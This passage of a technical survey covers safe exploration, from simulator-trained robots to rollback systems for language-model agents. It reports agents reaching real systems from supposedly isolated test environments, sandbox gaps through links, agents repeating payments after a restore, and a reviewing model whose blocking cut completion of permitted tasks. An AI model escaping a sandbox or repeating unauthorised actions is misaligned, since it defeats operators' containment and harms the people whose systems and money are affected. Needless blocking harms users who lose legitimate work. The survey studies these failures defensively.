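The estimate Q includes a penalty wherever the agent's models are uncertain. Suppose a broken crate has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.1, and discounting is negligible. For a push into the far corner, the robot predicts a cost of 0.02 and adds 0.05 for uncertainty. The total of 0.07 is within the budget, so the robot pushes. For a push near the ledge, it also predicts 0.02 but adds 0.12 for uncertainty. The total of 0.14 exceeds the budget, so the prior takes over. If a crate has already broken, the budget is used up and the prior controls the rest of the episode.

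The robot can go to places that the prior would avoid, as long as it expects that the prior can finish the episode safely from there. SOOPER's fallback exists before the robot takes its first step in the real world, unlike the return policy in *Leave no Trace*.

SOOPER trains the exploring policy in imagination, adding a curiosity reward for uncertainty to the task reward. An imagined rollout ends wherever the prior would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what the prior would have earned from that point. This teaches the agent to avoid triggering the prior when it can do better by itself. In the pole and car tasks, it triggered the prior less often as it learned. Without these endings, safety costs stayed high.

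### What has to be true of the simulator

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode stays within the budget in expectation. They also prove that the agent's average shortfall per episode, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. ActSafe's proof doesn't cover how well the agent performs while it is exploring.

The proof makes the usual assumptions of smooth physics, bell-shaped noise and calibrated uncertainty, and also assumes that the prior is safe under every model the agent considers plausible at the start. For a prior from a simulator, the plausible models are those that differ from the simulator by at most u, and the real system has to be one of them. The designers therefore have to know roughly how wrong the simulator is. If the simulator predicts that a crate slides 10 cm and they allow for an error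 of 5 cm, a real slide of 17 cm exceeds the limit and the guarantee doesn't apply. An allowance of 8 cm would cover that slide, but the prior would have to be more cautious.

In most of the experiments, the researchers trained the prior with domain randomisation and raised its cost wherever the randomised simulators disagreed about the next state. They tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the physics changed after the prior's training. It kept within the cost limit throughout learning on all five, and it did at least as well as any other method that kept within the limit.

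They then ran SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to get past tyres, as in Vignola and colleagues' test. The prior came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five runs, SOOPER ended up earning roughly twice as much reward as the prior and stayed within the limit throughout. It also did so in a second experiment, with a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead.

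The researchers also added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, violating the assumption about noise. SOOPER stayed safe in the simulated tasks, which suggests that a cautious enough prior can make up for some wrong assumptions. As with Vignola and colleagues' method, the limit applies only to the total cost of an episode, and the robot must be reset after each one.

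### What to bring back from the simulator

The simplest way to move from a simulator to a real robot is to transfer the policy that scored best. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) argues that this generally fails when the task needs much more precision than the simulator has, and that learning the rest through random exploration can take exponentially many real episodes. It proposes transferring policies that are good at exploring instead. The robot runs them in the real world, learns a new policy from the data, and compares it with the best policy from the simulator.

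That proposal aims to reduce the need for real data, which also means fewer chances for accidents. But a storeroom robot that has learned to explore thoroughly in a simulator may have learned to push crates over the ledge, because the ledge is part of the room it explores. Using the same exploration policy in a real storeroom would then carry over its most dangerous habit.

Carrying over the model can avoid this, because the robot can plan with the same knowledge but different goals. A robot that knows crates break when they fall can use that knowledge to avoid breaking them. The model can help even if it is incomplete. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference* (2024) used a simulator as the starting point for a learned model of a real remote-controlled car. The car had to turn quickly through 180 degrees and park, which made it drift, and the simulator didn't include drifting.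 The car still got close to the target in its first episode and parked almost perfectly by the tenth. Without the simulator, it did not move in the first episode and drove away from the target in the tenth.

Remonda and colleagues did something similar with a full-size racing car on an oval track. They trained a world model on simulated driving, then added 11 minutes of real driving along planned manoeuvres. The car then practised driving fast without leaving the track, in four sessions of eight attempts. After each session, they added the new data to the training set.

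| Session | Real data beforehand | Successful attempts | Best valid time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 minutes | 3 of 8 | None |
| 2 | 18 minutes | 5 of 8 | 51.4 s |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 6 of 8 | 50.2 s |
| 4 | 44 minutes | 8 of 8 | 49.6 s |

By the last session, real driving made up only about 1% of the data the car had trained on. Ten of the 32 attempts failed, five of them in the first session, when the model depended most on the simulator. When the researchers used real data alone, the car drove so erratically that they stopped the test for safety. They tested on one track, with one surface and no other cars, and they say the car can still break its safety limits while it adapts.

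In a simulated version of the experiment, the car's planner subtracted a penalty for uncertainty, measured by disagreement among its value estimates. Remonda and colleagues added the penalty because those estimates may still reflect the simulator's errors early on. Without it, failures during adaptation rose from 9 to 20, and the distance per failure fell from 37.6 miles to 8.3.

### Do the old habits last?

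Kadian and colleagues' wall-sliding agents show that a policy can keep a habit from the simulator when it moves to the real world. Their simulated training never taught them that a wall stops a robot, so they didn't learn to keep away from walls. CARL largely avoids this problem because it doesn't carry over a policy. It chooses each action afresh, so as soon as the scoring rule changes, it stops choosing the actions it took when crashes weren't penalised. It does keep its models, including any mistakes in them.

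Agents can also become less cautious as they keep learning. In Wendl and colleagues' simulated tasks, SOOPER and the other methods started from the same safe prior, but some of the others went over the cost limit during further training. That training changed the prior's behaviour, while SOOPER kept an unchanged copy to fall back on. In a harder navigation task, an agent with this fallback made little progress in 200 episodes when it learned its own policy from scratch, but it learned the task when its policy also started from the prior's behaviour.

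None of these experiments directly measures how much real-world harm comes from practising in a simulator where harm is not penalised. Measuring this would require giving two agents the same amount of practice on the same task in the same simulator, penalising only one for each crate it broke, and then counting the crates each broke in a real storeroom.

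## Can a software agent explore in a copy and undo what it did?

A copied computer system avoids many of the errors that spoil a simulated storeroom, because nobody has to estimate physical quantities such as friction. The stock database, for example, consists of files and running programs. A copy runs the same code, so a command that wipes the records in the copy would also wipe them in the original.

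Most agents that work in such copies are language models that run a command, read the output and decide what to run next. They rarely have a curiosity reward. Instead they explore by branching: they try several ways of doing a job, keep the one that works and abandon the rest. But every abandoned attempt actually ran, so the question of whether its effects were confined is the same as for a curious robot.

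### Fork, commit and abort

Wang and Zheng (2026) define the steps of this kind of search in *Fork, Explore, Commit*. *Forking* a system creates copies that each carry on separately from its current state. Nobody can write to the original while the copies exist. *Committing* a copy applies all its changes to the original in one indivisible step, and *aborting* it throws its changes away. Once one copy commits, the system invalidates the others, because they started from a state that no longer exists. A copy can also be forked, and its own copies then commit to it instead of the original.

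Suppose the storeroom's software agent has to add expiry dates to the stock records. It forks the database system three times and tries a different design in each copy. When one design passes the tests, the agent commits that copy, and the half-finished changes in the other two disappear.

Freezing the original prevents the kind of loss that Waghmare and Sufi produced, in which a restoration erased somebody else's later edit. But the storeroom's clerks can't record deliveries until the agent has finished. And because only one copy can be kept, the agent can't combine the good parts of different attempts. Wang and Zheng leave merging to future work.

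Duplicating every file for every attempt would be slow, so these systems use *copy-on-write*. Each copy shares the original's files and gets its own version of a file only when it first changes that file. With BranchFS, Wang and Zheng's file system, creating a copy took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the original held 100 files or 10,000. Committing a change of one megabyte took 2.1 milliseconds.

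Restoring files is not enough if programs are running. Suppose a program has loaded some stock records into memory, and the system then restores the files to a time before those records existed. The program still holds the records and may write them back to disk. BranchFS covers only files. Wang and Zheng also proposed a new Linux function that would manage the running programs in each copy, but had not built it.

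### Undoing a step in two milliseconds

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) built *DeltaBox* to save and restore files and a running program together, for agents that use *tree search*. Such an agent picks a promising earlier state, tries an action from there, scores the result and uses the scores to decide where to go next. Like Go-Explore, it often returns to saved states. In their tests, a 30-round search saved a state about 26 times and restored one about 28 times.

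A software agent can return to an earlier state by copying back the original files and repeating every command up to that point. This took 14.2 seconds on average, or more than six minutes over a whole search. Each step changed only about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the files, so DeltaBox saves only the changes.

For files, DeltaBox keeps a stack of layers, like transparent sheets, and only the top layer is writable. To save a state, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To return to that state, it switches back to the earlier stack and adds a new empty layer. Linux already has a layered file system, but its stack is fixed from the start. DeltaBox can change the stack while programs have files open, and the switch takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

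To save the contents of memory, DeltaBox has the agent's program duplicate itself and keeps the duplicate frozen as a template. To go back, it ends the current program and duplicates the template. The new program shares the template's memory until one of them changes it. DeltaBox also writes the program's state to disk in the background, and if it has discarded the template, it restores from disk in about 9 milliseconds.

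Saving takes about 11 milliseconds but doesn't slow the agent down, because it happens while the agent is waiting for the language model to reply. A separate program holds the connection to the language model, so the reply can arrive during the save.

| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, repeat the commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| CubeSandbox, which saves a whole virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
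| E2B, which also saves a whole virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

When researchers replayed 12 recorded searches, saving and restoring state with DeltaBox added 1–2% to the time that the language model and the commands took, compared with 64–86% for E2B and 74–104% for CubeSandbox. Replaying recorded searches shows how much time DeltaBox saves, but not whether agents solve more problems with it.

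Fast copying also helps with reinforcement learning, where an agent often makes many attempts from the same starting state. DeltaBox created up to 64 copies of one state in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. The researchers calculated that this speed would keep the graphics processors busy for at least 95% of each training step, compared with about two-thirds with E2B.

Saved states take up memory, and memory use grew 4.7-fold over 28 saves when the researchers kept every template. DeltaBox can skip the save after a command that only reads data, and in one search 77% of the saves followed such commands. It can also delete states that the search will never return to. The search might still return to one of the least-visited states, so deleting those instead would be simpler but could remove a state it needs.

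Dong and colleagues also use DeltaBox to clean up after software tests, which tend to leave temporary files behind. DeltaBox saves the computer's state before a test and restores it afterwards, keeping only the result, so the agent still learns whether its code works.

### How much of the computer goes back

DeltaBox is fast partly because it restores only the agent's program and the folder that holds the task's files. All the branches of a search share the operating system and every file outside that folder, and DeltaBox doesn't save those. If the agent changes a setting elsewhere on the machine, the change survives the rollback and affects the other branches. Saving a whole virtual machine takes hundreds of times longer than a DeltaBox restore, but it saves those settings as well.

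*TimeTravelContainer*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA, copies more. It forks an entire *container*, an isolated group of programs with their own files, including the programs' memory and the network connections between them. The container runs on a program that imitates the Linux operating system, so TimeTravelContainer can copy the operating system's records as ordinary data and doesn't need administrator rights on the computer.

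The researchers tested it with a chip-design program that takes more than a minute to reload a saved session. For one chip, saving a session and reloading it as a second copy took 86.5 seconds, while forking took 1.03 seconds. For a larger chip, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds. Six separately loaded sessions for the smaller chip used 25.1 gigabytes of memory, while six forked ones used 7.5. After each session had done some work of its own, the totals were 27.9 and 12.2 gigabytes. These tests also left out the language model, and the design program's calculations still take up most of the time in that workflow.

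| System | Files it covers | Running programs it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BranchFS | The workspace | None | 0.3 ms to fork |
| DeltaBox | The task's folder | The agent's program | 1.9 ms to restore |
| TimeTravelContainer | The whole container | All programs in the container | 1–3 s to fork a session of 5–9 gigabytes |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems copied very different amounts.

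A copy can also have gaps that its users don't expect. In BranchFS, a link to a fixed location outside the workspace leads to the real file, so an agent that edits the file through the link changes the original. In 2026, OpenAI (in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*) and Anthropic (in a disclosure on 30 July) both reported that their agents had reached real systems from test environments thought to be isolated.

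### The files go back, the agent remembers

*AgentRewind*, built by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), lets the agent itself decide when to go back, whereas in a tree search a separate program decides. The system saves the agent's files and conversation each time the agent asks the language model what to do next. An agent that is stuck can ask for a list of earlier points, choose one, and write a note about what it tried and why that failed. The system restores the files and conversation to that point, then inserts the note along with any earlier ones, so the agent knows about its mistake.

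The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 hidden requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and reports only the first that fails. A run ends when the agent succeeds, or when it fails the same requirement five times in a row.

All the requirements of a task apply to the same files, so meeting one can make another impossible. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's entire history and recover work that colleagues lost when somebody deleted their branches. Removing every trace of the passwords involves purging data that no branch refers to. If the agent does this first, it permanently destroys the lost work.

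| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The reviewing model blocked any action it judged unsafe. With GPT-5.4, this stopped the agent from finishing many tasks it could otherwise complete. The benchmark doesn't measure how much damage the reviewer prevented, so the figures show only the drop in completed tasks.

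In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and list a set of image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay exactly as they were. With the wrong setting, the listing program overwrote the damaged files with valid images. The agent that continued from there couldn't recreate the originals and met nine of the ten requirements. The agent that started over got the damaged files back every time but lost its library repairs, and it failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it had run the listing program, kept the repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

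The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 with parts of AgentRewind switched off.

| What happens when the agent goes back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and conversation restored, note kept | 87.8% |
| Only the files restored, note kept | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation restored, no note | 51.2% |
| Only the conversation restored, note kept | 43.9% |

An agent that never went back completed 62.2% of tasks, so two of the reduced versions were worse than having no rollback. Without a note, the agent forgets why it went back and can repeat the mistake. If the system restores only the conversation, the agent has the wrong idea of what is in its files.

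These results probably overstate how much rollback helps in ordinary work. The researchers wrote the 82 tasks so that requirements interfere with one another, and many involve operations that the tools themselves can't undo. With GPT-5.4 mini on these tasks, AgentRewind's lead over starting again in completed tasks was not statistically significant. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark by other researchers, where AgentRewind completed 83.1% of the 89 tasks, against 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting again. The agent also had a checking program that showed when it was stuck, which few real jobs provide.

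AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace, not running programs. It reloads the conversation up to the chosen point from a log without rerunning the commands, so a message the agent sent before that point isn't sent again. A message it sent after that point has still gone out, though, and the agent may now send another.

### Messages that have already gone

Suppose the software agent compares three suppliers by placing an order with each in a separate copy, but the copies are connected to the real mail server. When the agent commits one copy and aborts the others, it has still placed three real orders. It has also deleted its records of two of them, so the storeroom's owner may find out only when the crates arrive.

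Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ACRFence* that this is a case of the *output commit problem*, which researchers on crash recovery described decades ago. A computer that recovers from crashes by returning to a saved state must not release anything to the outside world that a later recovery would contradict. A cash machine, for example, can't take back banknotes. After a crash, the computer only needs to return to its latest safe state, so it can save its state before each output and never go back further. An exploring agent can't rely on this method, because it goes back on purpose, often to a point long before the output.

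Dong and colleagues point out that an agent can safely repeat an outside request that changes nothing, such as downloading a software package. For requests that do change something, they list three remedies that depend on cooperation from outside the sandbox.

The system can hold back each copy's outgoing messages until the agent commits to one copy, then send that copy's messages and discard the rest. Wang and Zheng propose this for BranchFS but have not built it. Holding messages back works when they need no reply. But if the agent asks a supplier whether it has 40 crates of bulbs, the copy can't continue unless the system actually sends the question. The agent could guess the reply, but it would then be exploring in imagination again. An order can also fail when the system sends it, after the agent has planned everything else around it.

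If the remote service supports *transactions*, it can keep the agent's changes provisional until the agent confirms them. The agent can delete records in a remote stock database, look at the result and cancel, and it sees real replies throughout. But many services, including email, don't offer this. Databases also commonly make other users wait for a record that somebody is changing, so an agent that keeps its transactions open for an hour while it explores could delay other users for that long.

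Otherwise, the agent can take a *compensating action*, such as cancelling the order. As discussed at the start, compensation doesn't make a step reversible, and its costs add up in a search. If an agent tries ten suppliers in ten copies and each charges €15 for a cancellation, the nine abandoned attempts cost €135. The agent also needs the order numbers to cancel, so somebody has to store them where rollback can't erase them.

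Services often guard against accidental repeats by giving each request a reference number and ignoring a second request with the same number. This works for an ordinary program, which sends exactly the same request after a restart. But a language model writes its request afresh, and small differences can make it look new. Zheng and colleagues tested this with one coding agent and simulated services. The agent repeated a completed action in all ten trials in which they restored it to a point before that action, and in none of the ten trials without a restore.

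### Checking a restore before it happens

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, by Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), gives a method for deciding in advance whether a rollback would cause this kind of trouble. In their example, a school lets an agent buy one laptop. The agent saves its state, gets the school's approval and authorises a payment to supplier R. It then restores the saved state to look at supplier L. The restored files contain no record of the approval or the authorised payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay L as well.

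The remedy is a record that rollback doesn't touch and the agent can't edit. It lists the steps of the task, the results that must still be deliverable, everything already authorised, and which requests refer to the same action. When the restored agent asks for approval again, the system matches the request to the existing approval and reuses it. It refuses the payment to L because the school's rules allow only one supplier to be paid.

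Before each fork, restore or merge, a checking program lists every way the agent could still finish the task within the rules. It removes any that could, partway through, make a required result impossible to reach, and repeats this until nothing more needs removing. The agent may follow any of the ways that remain. If none remain, the system refuses the operation and gives a proof that no safe way to continue exists.

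The repeated check matters because two plans that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, a company might normally get approval before installing software, but in an emergency install it first and file a report afterwards. An agent that must keep both options open has no safe way to start. If it installs first, it can no longer follow the normal procedure, and if the system makes it wait for approval, it can no longer follow the emergency one. The checker would refuse a fork that required both.

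Zheng and colleagues prove that the checker accepts an operation exactly when a safe way to continue exists, and they verified parts of the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the trusted system and the school has stated its rules correctly. The method prevents a second mistake but can't undo the first, so the payment to R stays authorised.

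The method also requires a finite list of possible requests, registered in advance, and the system refuses anything not on it. This suits a purchasing procedure better than open-ended exploration, in which the agent is supposed to try things nobody has listed. The list of ways to finish can also become very long. For example, ten steps that can happen in any order can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways.

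### Asking a language model what would happen

An agent can't fork a website that belongs to somebody else, but it can predict what an action would do before taking it. A language model that has read about many websites may be able to make that prediction. Gu and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* and called their agent WebDreamer.

At each step, WebDreamer considers several possible actions, such as clicking a button or typing in a search box. A language model describes what each action would lead to, then judges how far that would advance the task. The agent carries out only the most promising action and starts again from the real result. The language model serves the same role as the learned world model in Plan2Explore, but its knowledge comes from text rather than the agent's own experience.

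Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping, classified-ad and discussion sites. An agent that acted without looking ahead completed about 18% of the tasks, and WebDreamer, which imagines the results of actions before choosing one, completed about 24%. A tree search that took the actions and then backtracked completed about 26%, but needed several times as many steps on the sites. Imagining the results therefore gave most of the benefit of searching in a copy, and it also works where no copy exists.

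The predictions can be poor. In *Web Agents with World Models* (2025), Chae and colleagues showed language models a web page and an action, and asked which of two pages would come next. The models were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 83% for people. Chae and colleagues then trained a model on recorded browsing to predict only what would change on the page. Using its predictions, an agent based on GPT-4o completed about 17% of the tasks on a similar benchmark, up from about 13%. Both studies used models from 2024, and newer ones probably predict better.

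Better average accuracy may not help with the actions that matter most. Suppose a button marked "Continue" opens an order review page on most suppliers' sites but places the order at once on one of them. A language model that has learned the usual design will predict a review page, and the agent will click. Asking the model several times might not reveal the error, because the answers could all be wrong in the same way, as the five predictors' answers were at the ledge. Choosing the action with the best predicted result also makes model exploitation more likely.

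Recognising that an action might be permanent is easier than predicting its result. An agent can tell that pressing "Place order" might be permanent without knowing which page comes next. DeltaBox uses a similar rule when it decides whether to skip a save. It has a list of commands known to only read data, and it assumes any command it doesn't recognise might change something. An agent could treat unfamiliar buttons the same way and ask a person before pressing them.
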